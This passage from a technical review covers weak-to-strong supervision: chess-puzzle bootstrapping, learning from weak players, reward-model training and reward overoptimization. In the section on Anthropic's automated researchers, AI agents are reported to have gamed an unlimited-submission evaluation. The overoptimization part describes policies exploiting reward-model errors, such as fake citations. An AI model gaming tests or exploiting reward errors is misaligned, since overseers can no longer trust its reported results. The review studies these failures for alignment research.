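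final student: 35.6 + 0.4 × (65 − 35.6) ≈ 47.4%.

This example is optimistic because each intermediate student is less accurate than a model of the same size trained on correct answers, so the later gaps are wider than they look. But bootstrapping also raised PGR in the actual experiments, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had flattened out without bootstrapping.

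In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the text tasks and not at all in reward modeling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because PGR did not fall in those settings as the gap widened. Text students already did better across wide gaps, and in reward modeling PGR was low even across narrow ones, so several small steps had no clear advantage over one large step.

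This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the example above, a PGR of 0.1 at every step would still take the chain to about 28%, nearly four points better than direct training. If reward models showed no improvement, the gain may have been too small to detect. Alternatively, an intermediate student's labels may be less useful than its accuracy suggests, because it passes on mistakes it learned from the first supervisor.

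*Trust Functions* also tested a chain of Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. With ordinary weak labels, the chain raised the final student's accuracy only from 38.1% to 39.1%. This small gain fits Burns and colleagues' explanation, since PGR in this family was already high across the widest gap.

The chain worked better when a filter selected the labels at each step. With filtering, the final student reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it trained directly on filtered labels from the smallest model and 40.0% when it trained on an equal number of correct labels. But the filter detected wrong labels best after training on 50,000 correctly labeled puzzles, as many as the ceiling models trained on. Supervision that relies on that many correct answers is not weak in the way that supervision of a superhuman model would be.

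### Training only on easy puzzles

A weak supervisor is likely to be right more often on easy puzzles than on hard ones. To study the effect of difficulty without label errors, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. They set the maximum puzzle rating at various levels from 800 to 1300 and used 50,000 puzzles for each, except at 800, where they used 25,000 because there were not enough. They tested the models on puzzles of all ratings.

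Even models trained only on puzzles rated up to 800 did well on the full test set, and on average the finetuned models beat the zero-shot baseline. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, which are considerably harder than the training puzzles. By the Elo formula, someone who solves 900-rated puzzles half the time would solve a 1500-rated one about 3% of the time.

On puzzles rated above 2000, however, the finetuned models did no better than they had with prompting alone, and in some cases slightly worse. The average improved because of gains on easier puzzles. Every training label was correct, so label errors cannot explain the lack of progress on the hardest puzzles. A model that practices only on easy puzzles may learn to look for quick wins, which could hurt it in positions that require subtler moves.

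Keeping only a weak supervisor's most confident labels would have limited benefit, because those labels would come mostly from easy puzzles. Training on easy puzzles did not improve performance on the hardest ones, even when every answer was correct.

*Trust Functions* provides some evidence that training on easier, weakly labeled puzzles helps only smaller students. Its filter tended to keep puzzles with lower ratings, so the researchers checked whether this alone explained the filter's benefit. They trained students on randomly chosen weakly labeled puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set. Compared with an ordinary random sample, this raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student from 22.1% to 24.8% and the 4-billion-parameter student from 27.0% to 29.7%. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter student from 33.7% to 32.7% and the 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1% to 35.9%.

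### Learning from many weaker players

In all these experiments, a student learns from one supervisor at a time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether a model that learns from the games of many weak players can outplay all of them. They trained 50-million-parameter models from scratch to predict the text of Lichess games. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. None received the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The researchers estimated each model's strength from 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels.

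The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At temperature 1, a model that gives a move a probability of 30% plays it 30% of the time. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. At temperature 1, neither model outplayed the best players in its data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players even at low temperature.

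Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise chooses among six worse moves, playing each 10% of the time. A model that has learned these habits perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, it plays the move the players choose most often, in effect the winner of a vote among them, so it finds the best move every time.

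Zhang and colleagues prove that the lower temperature is necessary in their idealized setting. If k players contribute equally, a perfect learner reproduces the average of their choices, and its expected score R is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k.

An average can't exceed its largest member, so without a change in temperature the model can never beat the best player.

Averaging fails when players make the same mistakes. If every player in the example finds the best move 40% of the time but falls for the same trap the other 60%, the low-temperature model falls for the trap every time and does worse than any of them.

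Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This uneven gain is what one would expect if voting mainly removes occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to beat its players because their games were less varied. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Moves were indeed less varied in the games with higher rating limits, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Another possible explanation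 is that a 50-million-parameter model can't play much above 1500 from move text alone, whatever games it learns from.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the averaging explanation outside chess, where they could control the errors directly. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew only some of these facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. They finetuned GPT-2, a small language model, on text from these experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

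Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways a model could outperform its sources even if their errors are not independent. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model sees more correct statements than false ones on each subject, even if many non-experts share a misconception about it. The model could also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

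Averaging can work with a single source if its errors are random. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature lets a model beat one expert who sometimes plays the best move and otherwise picks a move at random. If there are 30 possible moves and the expert picks at random 93% of the time, the best move still has a probability of about 10%, compared with 3% for each of the others. A model that learns these probabilities can therefore identify the best move.

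This might help explain the Qwen3 results. The supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, so if its training labels were about as accurate, more than nine in ten were wrong. Yet the 14-billion-parameter student came within two points of its ceiling. If the wrong moves were scattered, the labels would still have favored the right kind of move across many similar positions. But a trained model's mistakes are unlikely to be completely random, and nobody has tested this explanation.

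The students in the OpenAI experiment also answered at temperature 0, so they had the same chance to average out random mistakes, but they recovered almost none of the gap when their supervisor was very small. Each puzzle had one label, which was the single supervisor's most probable move. If that supervisor consistently misses queen sacrifices, the labels will be wrong on those puzzles, and there are no moves from other players to offset the errors.

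To do better, the student has to rely on what it learned about chess in pretraining, from games by players rated 1800 or higher. The models in *Transcendence* had no such games to learn from, and their improvement came from what weak players collectively got right. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

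## Reward modeling

Burns and colleagues got their worst results on reward modeling, even though the task has only two possible answers, which makes it look more like text classification than chess. Results from later experiments on open data range from similar failures to almost complete recovery of the gap.

### How pairwise training works

Each training example contains a conversation ending with a user's message, two candidate responses to it, and a human rater's choice between them. The reward model scores each response separately, and the probability that the second is better is σ(score₂ − score₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

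Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The first response recommends blotting the stain with cold water, and the second recommends bleach in a long, confident paragraph. The human rater chose the first. A strong student currently scores the responses 1.5 and 0.7, so its probability that the second is better is σ(−0.8), or about 0.31. The weak supervisor tends to score long answers higher and gives the responses 0.4 and 1.0, so its label for the same probability is σ(0.6), or about 0.65.

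The student's loss on this example is

−[0.65 · log 0.31 + 0.35 · log 0.69] ≈ 0.89.

Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the bleach answer and lowering the score of the other answer. The gradient on each score has a magnitude of 0.65 − 0.31 = 0.34, the difference between the label and the student's probability. If the label were the rater's own choice, it would be 0, and the gradient would have a magnitude of 0.31 and the opposite sign.

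The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged, so a score means little on its own. The "correct" label is also less reliable than in a science quiz, because it records one rater's choice, and another rater might have chosen differently.

### OpenAI's results on ChatGPT data

Burns and colleagues used a mixture of the comparison datasets that OpenAI had collected for training ChatGPT's reward models. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment or check whether something unusual about the comparisons affected the results.

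The researchers turned each language model into a reward model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They trained each model in batches of 220 comparisons, without early stopping, and made one pass through its data, fewer than in the text or chess experiments.

Students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student had only slightly more compute than its supervisor, and it stayed roughly constant as the gap widened. Nearly all students still beat their supervisors, but only slightly. If a supervisor agreed with the raters 62% of the time and the ceiling model 72%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 63%. Recovering half of the gap, as GPT-4 typically did on the text tasks, would put it at 67%.

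### Finetuning on the responses without the preferences

The students in this experiment were base models, whereas developers usually build a reward model from a model that has already learned to imitate good responses. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this imitation training that needed no new data, which they call generative finetuning. They took the conversations and responses from the comparison data, removed the raters' choices, and trained the student to predict the text of every response. They then trained the student on the weak labels as before.

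The text included the assistant responses that raters had ranked worst, so in principle the model could not learn from this step which responses people preferred. The step's purpose was to make features of the responses more salient to the model before it judged them.

Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same finetuning. In a separate run, the supervisors also received it, and PGR still improved.

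Burns and colleagues then combined generative finetuning with early stopping, ending each student's training when it was most accurate on the correct labels. Early stopping alone typically added about 5 points of PGR. Together, the two steps brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, which they consider competitive with their text and chess results.

The stopping step requires someone to know the right answers throughout training. The supervisor of a superhuman model would not know them, so the step is not a usable method, and Burns and colleagues describe it as cheating. Choosing the highest point on a noisy accuracy curve also overstates the student's accuracy at that point. The 30–40% figure is therefore an estimate of what a very good stopping rule might achieve.

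Generative finetuning has a different weakness. Some of the responses may have come from people or from models stronger than the student, so the student could pick up new abilities by learning to predict them. Part of the gain might then come from the responses themselves and not from better use of the weak labels. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting responses only from weaker models to rule this out, but they did not do so.

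### Anthropic's automated researchers

In 2026, Wen and colleagues had agents try to raise PGR, mostly on chat preferences. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was substantial, the supervisor was better than chance, and each finetuning run took less than two hours.

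The training comparisons came from two open datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the second as more than 40,000 human-annotated examples from tasks that include science, programming and conversations in several languages. The test set combined held-out comparisons from these datasets with comparisons from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. A student therefore could not get a high PGR just by learning one group of raters' habits.

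Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the confident ones;
- eliciting the student's own judgments without labels;
- using reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. This cost about $18,000, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

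The agents did better when the researchers gave each a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on similar ideas. Anthropic reports that they still reached nearly three times the human-tuned PGR.

#### How one of the methods works

EM Posterior, one of the agents' methods, reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong and combines it with the strong model's own prediction before any training. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden facts and refitting a model of how they produced the data. Here the hidden fact is which response is better.

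1. The untrained strong model reads both responses, labeled A and B, and has to name the better one. The method records the log-probability of "A" minus that of "B". It repeats this with several wordings of the question and with the responses in both orders, because a model may favor whichever response comes first. The average of these margins becomes the strong model's initial probability that A is better.
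2. The method then describes each example by four features. These are the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the supervisor and the strong model agree.
3. From these features, it estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example. One formula gives the probability that the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and another gives the probability that it chooses A when B is better. The method fits both formulas to the weak labels alone, without any correct answers.
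4. Bayes' rule combines the strong model's initial probability with the weak label. The method then adjusts the resulting probabilities, keeping the confident ones sharp and softening the uncertain ones.
5. The student trains on these revised labels. Its predictions then help to produce a new estimate of the supervisor's reliability and a new set of labels. This happens twice.

Suppose the average margin is 1.4 in favor of A, which gives an initial probability of σ(1.4), or about 0.8, while the supervisor says B. If the method estimates that the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such examples, the revised probability that A is better is

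(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31,

so the label still favors B. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time on such examples, the probability is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73,

and the label changes to A. The confidence loss in the text experiments also gave weight to the student's own answers, but the same weight on every example. EM Posterior gives them more weight where the supervisor seems less reliable.

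Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, relied even more on the strong model. It looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that separated better responses from worse ones, and used the weak labels only to decide which end meant "better". It then trained the student mainly on examples where this signal agreed with the supervisor. The last stage, which used no labels, made small random changes to the student and favored those that made its choices more confident and less dependent on the order of the responses.

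The simplest published method trained the student first on the half of the examples on which the supervisor was most confident, then on the full set at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68 without using the strong model's own predictions. A hand-tuned method that kept only the confident labels was far less successful, so the order of the examples may matter more than the selection.

#### What scoring without limits does to the result

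The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods rather than to measure the final one. The best score therefore partly reflects luck. If 100 versions of a method all had a true PGR of 0.80, and chance shifted each score by about 0.05 in either direction, the best would score about 0.93 on average.

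None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would game the evaluation. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Even without the disqualified entries, the 0.97 is best read as the highest score that a long search found on one test set, and the same method would probably score lower on new comparisons.

#### Math, code and a production model

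Tasks that the agents did not use to develop the methods provide a better test of them. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to judging answers to math problems and solutions to programming problems. They could adjust training settings but not add or remove parts of a method. Both test sets included unfamiliar material: competition problems for math, and problems harder than those in the training set for code.

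The method that did best on chat recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on code, where it about doubled the best human-tuned result. The second method recovered 0.75 on math but made the results on code worse. It depended heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much less accurate on code than on math. The best method's results on math and code are good evidence that its success on chat was not only luck on that test set.

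The researchers also tried an automated method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using comparisons of how helpful its responses were. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. If the technical report is right, the method that reached a PGR of 0.97 has not been tested at that scale.

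Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to margins that were too weak to correct the labels. In the earlier example, the label changed to A because the strong model initially gave A a probability of 0.8. With a margin of only 0.1, that probability would have started at about 0.52, and even a supervisor that was right just 60% of the time would have lowered it to about 0.42, leaving the label wrong. The researchers had only asked the model to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first might produce clearer preferences. Until someone tries this, it is unclear whether the failure was due to the method or to how the model was asked.

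### Training on one set of preferences and testing on another

People want different things from a response, and a reward model has to judge requests unlike those in its training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether a student's advantage over its supervisor carries over to other preference datasets, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The researchers trained the supervisor and student on one dataset, then tested them on that dataset and the other two in the same category.

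The datasets differ in subject matter, response length and the source of their preferences, so a fall in accuracy could have several causes. The average preferred response is 389 tokens long in HelpSteer3 (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The preferences in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, not from people.

The researchers used two pairs of models: Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B with Qwen3 8B. The table gives the helpfulness results for naive finetuning, averaged over three runs. "Lead elsewhere" is the student's lead over its supervisor, in percentage points, on each of the other two datasets.

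| Training dataset | Models | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR | Lead elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 32% | +1.5, +4.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Llama | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% | +4.6, +5.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 73% | +5.8, +0.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% | −88% | 0.0, +0.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Qwen | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 173% | +5.6, +5.2 |
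| UltraFeedback | Qwen | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | −89% | +3.6, +1.4 |

The extreme PGRs come from tiny gaps between the supervisor and the ceiling. In the last row, the gap is less than half a point, about as much as accuracy typically varied between runs.

The student usually also outperformed its supervisor on datasets it had not trained on. Across both categories, there were 24 combinations of models, training dataset and new test dataset. The naive student was ahead in 22, level in one, and behind by 0.04 points in the other. Its average lead was about 2.4 points on new datasets, compared with 1.2 points on the dataset it had trained on.

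However, accuracy itself often fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% there but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing. Le and colleagues conclude that good results on familiar data can hide failure elsewhere. That is true of accuracy, but weak labels caused only a small part of the fall. Even when a strong model was trained on correct labels from one dataset, it scored an average of 5.22 points lower on a second dataset than a model trained on the second dataset's correct labels. Naive finetuning on weak labels widened this gap by another 1.15 points.

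Ordinary reward models have trouble with unfamiliar preferences too. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 leading reward models on 1,097 examples covering a wide range of preferences. The best model picked the right response from several candidates only 49.27% of the time.

Weak labels sometimes reduced accuracy more than they did on average. A Llama model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, 6.6 points more than a student naively finetuned on weak labels. Adding the confidence loss closed this gap but left the student less accurate than its supervisor on HelpSteer3. Averaged over all the datasets, the confidence loss did about as well as naive finetuning.

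Le and colleagues had more success with a method called ANCHOR, which limits how far weak labels can change the student's internal representations. During training, a frozen copy of the original strong model reads the same responses. The loss becomes

L = L_weak + λ · D,

where L_weak is the ordinary loss on the weak labels and D is the mean squared difference between the internal activations of the two models. With λ set to 0.0001, the student can still adapt to the task but pays a penalty for moving far from what it learned earlier.

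ANCHOR reduced the extra accuracy loss caused by weak labels on new datasets from 1.15 points to 0.23. On familiar data, its students were on average slightly more accurate than the ceiling models. It could do little about the 5.22 points of loss that weak labels did not cause, and in one case it did harm, when a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

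The researchers also used the Llama reward models to choose the best of four responses to UltraFeedback requests. ANCHOR picked the best response 2.2 percentage points more often than naive finetuning did. The researchers did not train a policy against any of these reward models. Doing so could expose errors that a fixed set of responses does not.

### Scoring the steps of an argument

All the reward models discussed so far score a whole response. A process reward model instead scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so it can be used to reject an argument that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trained such models for biology, where having experts check millions of steps would be very expensive.

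The questions ask, for example, whether reducing the activity of one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, with more than 4.2 million steps. Each step's weak label was the majority vote of two kinds of source. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged the step under three different prompts, each of which included the correct final answer. Smaller models also continued the reasoning from the step eight times, and counted the step as good if enough of the continuations reached the correct answer.

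The student was another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one-eighth the size of the main judge. "Weak" here refers to noisy labels, not labels from a less capable model. The steps had no expert labels, so the researchers could not train a ceiling model or calculate PGR.

DC-W2S sorts the labels by how much the different sources agree about a step and how much they agree about the 20 steps most similar to it. It includes the similar steps because a label is more trustworthy if the sources label that kind of step reliably. It then uses this sorting to choose which chains the student trains on and which labels within them to ignore.

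To evaluate the reward model, Chan and colleagues generated eight chains of reasoning for each question and took the answer from the chain the model scored highest. They measured results by F1, which penalizes both missed positives and false alarms. With all the labels, the reward model reached an average F1 of 68.5%. A majority vote among the eight answers reached 57.8%, and selecting the chain with the 32-billion-parameter judge reached 50.7%.

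The student did far better than its main judge, but the comparison is uneven. The judge had the correct final answer when it labeled the training steps, but presumably not when it selected chains in the test. The student also learned from the continuations, which used the correct answers. When a 4-billion-parameter model replaced the large judge in the labeling, the average F1 was almost the same, at 68.6%. The known answers may therefore have contributed more than the judge's ability.

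The sorting mainly reduced the amount of data needed. On a type of cell that the reward model had not trained on, 100,000 selected chains gave an F1 of about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for all 351,000. Training only on labels with both kinds of agreement, about 62% of the total, worked nearly as well as training on all of them.

On a different biology task, about how genetic variants lead to disease, the labels that looked least reliable gave better results in one version of the method. Training only on labels with neither kind of agreement gave an F1 of 89.5%, compared with 86.1% for labels with both. Chan and colleagues suggest that some of the disputed steps are hard rather than wrong, which would fit the text experiments, where harder examples helped.

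### Whether the problem is reward modeling itself

Anthropic's three tasks used the same supervisor and student, so they allow a fairer comparison between preferences and factual judgments than OpenAI's closed data does. Human-tuned methods mostly recovered about 0.2 of the gap. The best of them did about as well on chat, which tests preferences, as on code, where correctness is a factual question like those in the text classification experiments. This suggests that weak labels are not especially bad for teaching preferences.

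The results of Le and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that reward modeling itself causes poor recovery. Averaged over their two pairs of models and six datasets, the naive student was 1.2 points more accurate than its supervisor and 1.0 points less accurate than the ceiling. It therefore recovered about 54% of the average gap, using the same kind of pairwise training on soft labels as Burns and colleagues. The difference in model size was modest, but the students of Burns and colleagues rarely recovered more than 20% even across small gaps in size.

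The student's starting model is a more likely explanation. The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments both used base models as students, and neither recovered much of the performance gap with standard methods. Le and colleagues used students that had already been finetuned as assistants. Generative finetuning gives a base model some of the same preparation, and it raised PGR on the ChatGPT data. But preparation can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen students scored below their supervisors on three of the six datasets. A direct test would train a base model and its assistant version on the same weak labels, which none of these experiments did.

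The dataset also has a large effect. The same two Llama models had a PGR of 32% on HelpSteer3 and 99% on Anthropic Helpful, so the 10% on ChatGPT data may partly reflect the particular comparisons in that dataset, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

The poor results of 2023 seem to come more from the data and the students' starting point than from reward modeling itself. This doesn't mean that weak supervision of reward models is dependable. In both of the later preference studies, the student had at most eight times as many parameters as its supervisor, or about 64 times the compute by EleutherAI's rule of thumb, so the results provide little evidence about gaps as wide as the largest in OpenAI's experiments. The only attempt to apply one of the new methods to a production model produced no measurable gain.

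## Training a strong policy on a weak reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model that learned from people's choices. Burns and colleagues studied only the reward model, assuming that the goal is to make it as accurate as possible, but they drew a conclusion about RLHF as a whole. In the introduction to the first version of their paper, they call their results evidence that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work. The abstract uses "may" instead of "will likely", as does the introduction to the version published at the ICML conference in 2024. In that version, they add that it would be interesting to study directly how well weak reward models can align policies.

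"May" fits the evidence better, because a reward model's accuracy doesn't determine how good a policy it produces. A policy might learn well from a mediocre reward model, or it might find the few responses that an accurate one badly misjudges. A direct test would train the same strong policy twice, once against a reward model that learned from weak labels and once against one that learned from correct labels. The available studies supervise strong policies in four other ways:

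- Reinforcement learning against a small reward model: the strong policy writes responses and the small model scores them.
- Preference optimization: the strong policy learns from a smaller model's preferences, without a separate reward model.
- Learning from trajectories: a weaker agent attempts a task many times, and the strong policy learns from the recorded actions.
- Reinforcement learning with noisy or self-generated rewards: some of the rewards are wrong, or they depend on the policy's own answers.

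### Why optimization differs from labeling

A reward model's accuracy is an average over responses already collected. If the model badly misjudges one response in a thousand, about one comparison in 500 will include such a response, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But training a policy against the reward model makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score high only by mistake.

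Best-of-n selection shows the effect without any training. The policy writes n responses to a request, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which makes it about as accurate as many real ones.

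The scores have a variance of 2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the selected response has an average score of

1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50.

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the selected response's score. Its true quality is about 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the choice had been made by true quality. The score is therefore twice the true quality for the selected response, even though it was unbiased across all 16.

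More generally, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that for independent, normally distributed quality and error

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality. Under these assumptions, selecting from more responses partly favors scoring errors but never lowers expected quality.

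Rare, extreme errors change this. In the last two columns of the table, one response in a thousand contains a trick, such as a convincing fake citation, that earns a score of 10 although the response's true quality is −3.

| Responses to choose from | Score, normal errors | True quality, normal errors | Score, with rare trick | True quality, with rare trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 1.18 |
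| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −1.05 |

With 100 responses to choose from, one that uses the trick is selected about 10% of the time, and the average quality is still higher than with 16. With 1,000, one that uses the trick is selected 63% of the time. Overoptimization has then made the selected response worse on average than one chosen at random, although its score has almost doubled.

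True quality is the score minus the error, so expected quality falls when expected error rises by more than one point for each extra point of score. This never happens with the normally distributed errors in the example, because a very high score usually requires both high quality and a favorable error. If extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, the highest scores come mostly from error.

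### Reinforcement learning against a small reward model

Measuring overoptimization with human raters would require very many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its "gold scores" as true quality. They used this gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model.

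Most of these reward models were smaller than the policy, so they were weak supervisors in the usual sense, but their scores were used to train the policy directly rather than to train a strong student reward model.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. To calculate it, one takes responses from the new policy, finds the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become, and averages the results. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

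best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines how soon the decline begins. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models produced policies with higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward-model size, so the advantage of a larger model appeared as a smaller β. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak gain, because the formula peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain equals βd. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from about 1.36 to about 1.79.

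More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The researchers found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If so, a small reward model is a worse teacher only because it predicts preferences less accurately.

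Gao and colleagues tested whether stronger policies exploit a weak reward model more by comparing policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The reward model had 12 million parameters, 1/500 as many as the larger policy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

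This is the most direct evidence on whether weak rewards guide strong policies poorly, and it only partly supports the claim. A smaller reward model limits how much a policy can improve, but the stronger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors more than the weaker one. The stronger policy's smaller gain could mean that it had less room to improve, or that the reward model could not identify its best responses. Training the same policy directly on the gold scores would help separate these explanations. The experiment used only two policy sizes, both far smaller than current leading models, so the result may not hold for much more capable policies.

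A common safeguard is to reduce the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, this penalty did not improve the gold score at any KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. Choosing when to stop requires access to the true quality, as it does with early stopping in reward modeling.

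#### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons behind its reward model. In their theoretical setting, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to a given request, and M is the number of comparisons. If the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in true quality can be no larger than

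σ √( 2 · min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] ).

K limits how selective the policy can be, and the logarithm limits how much information the comparisons can provide. This second limit exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and any response not compared has average expected quality. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the reward model or how it was trained.

With p at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 8.7, so the gain cannot exceed 4.2σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 4%. Moving the policy beyond a K of about 8.7 cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization. The useful amount of optimization therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

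Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 requests, enough for 300,000 separate comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It held across reward-model sizes, with noisy labels, and for both best-of-n selection and a method that reweights the policy's responses toward higher scores. The fit may not be as good for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly changes the policy, because both methods tested choose among responses the starting policy already writes.

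#### Why accuracy is not enough

Le and colleagues found that some students trained on weak labels were almost as accurate as their ceilings. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily a better one to train on. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher score, whereas the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on how much scores vary among the responses the policy generates. If those scores are nearly the same, the policy learns slowly.

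Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response equally often. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the push toward the good response is 0.5 × 0.5 times the difference between their rewards. A reward model that always ranks them correctly, but gives them 0.51 and 0.50, produces a push of 0.0025. Another gives 1 to the response it prefers and 0 to the other, but prefers the wrong one for 10% of requests. Its average push is

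0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2,

which is 80 times as strong despite the errors.

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would solve the problem in this example. In practice, the same reward model can clearly separate one policy's responses but barely separate another's, so the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. The theorem is about how long a policy takes to reach a given improvement. A less accurate reward model may be better at first and still lead to worse overoptimization later.

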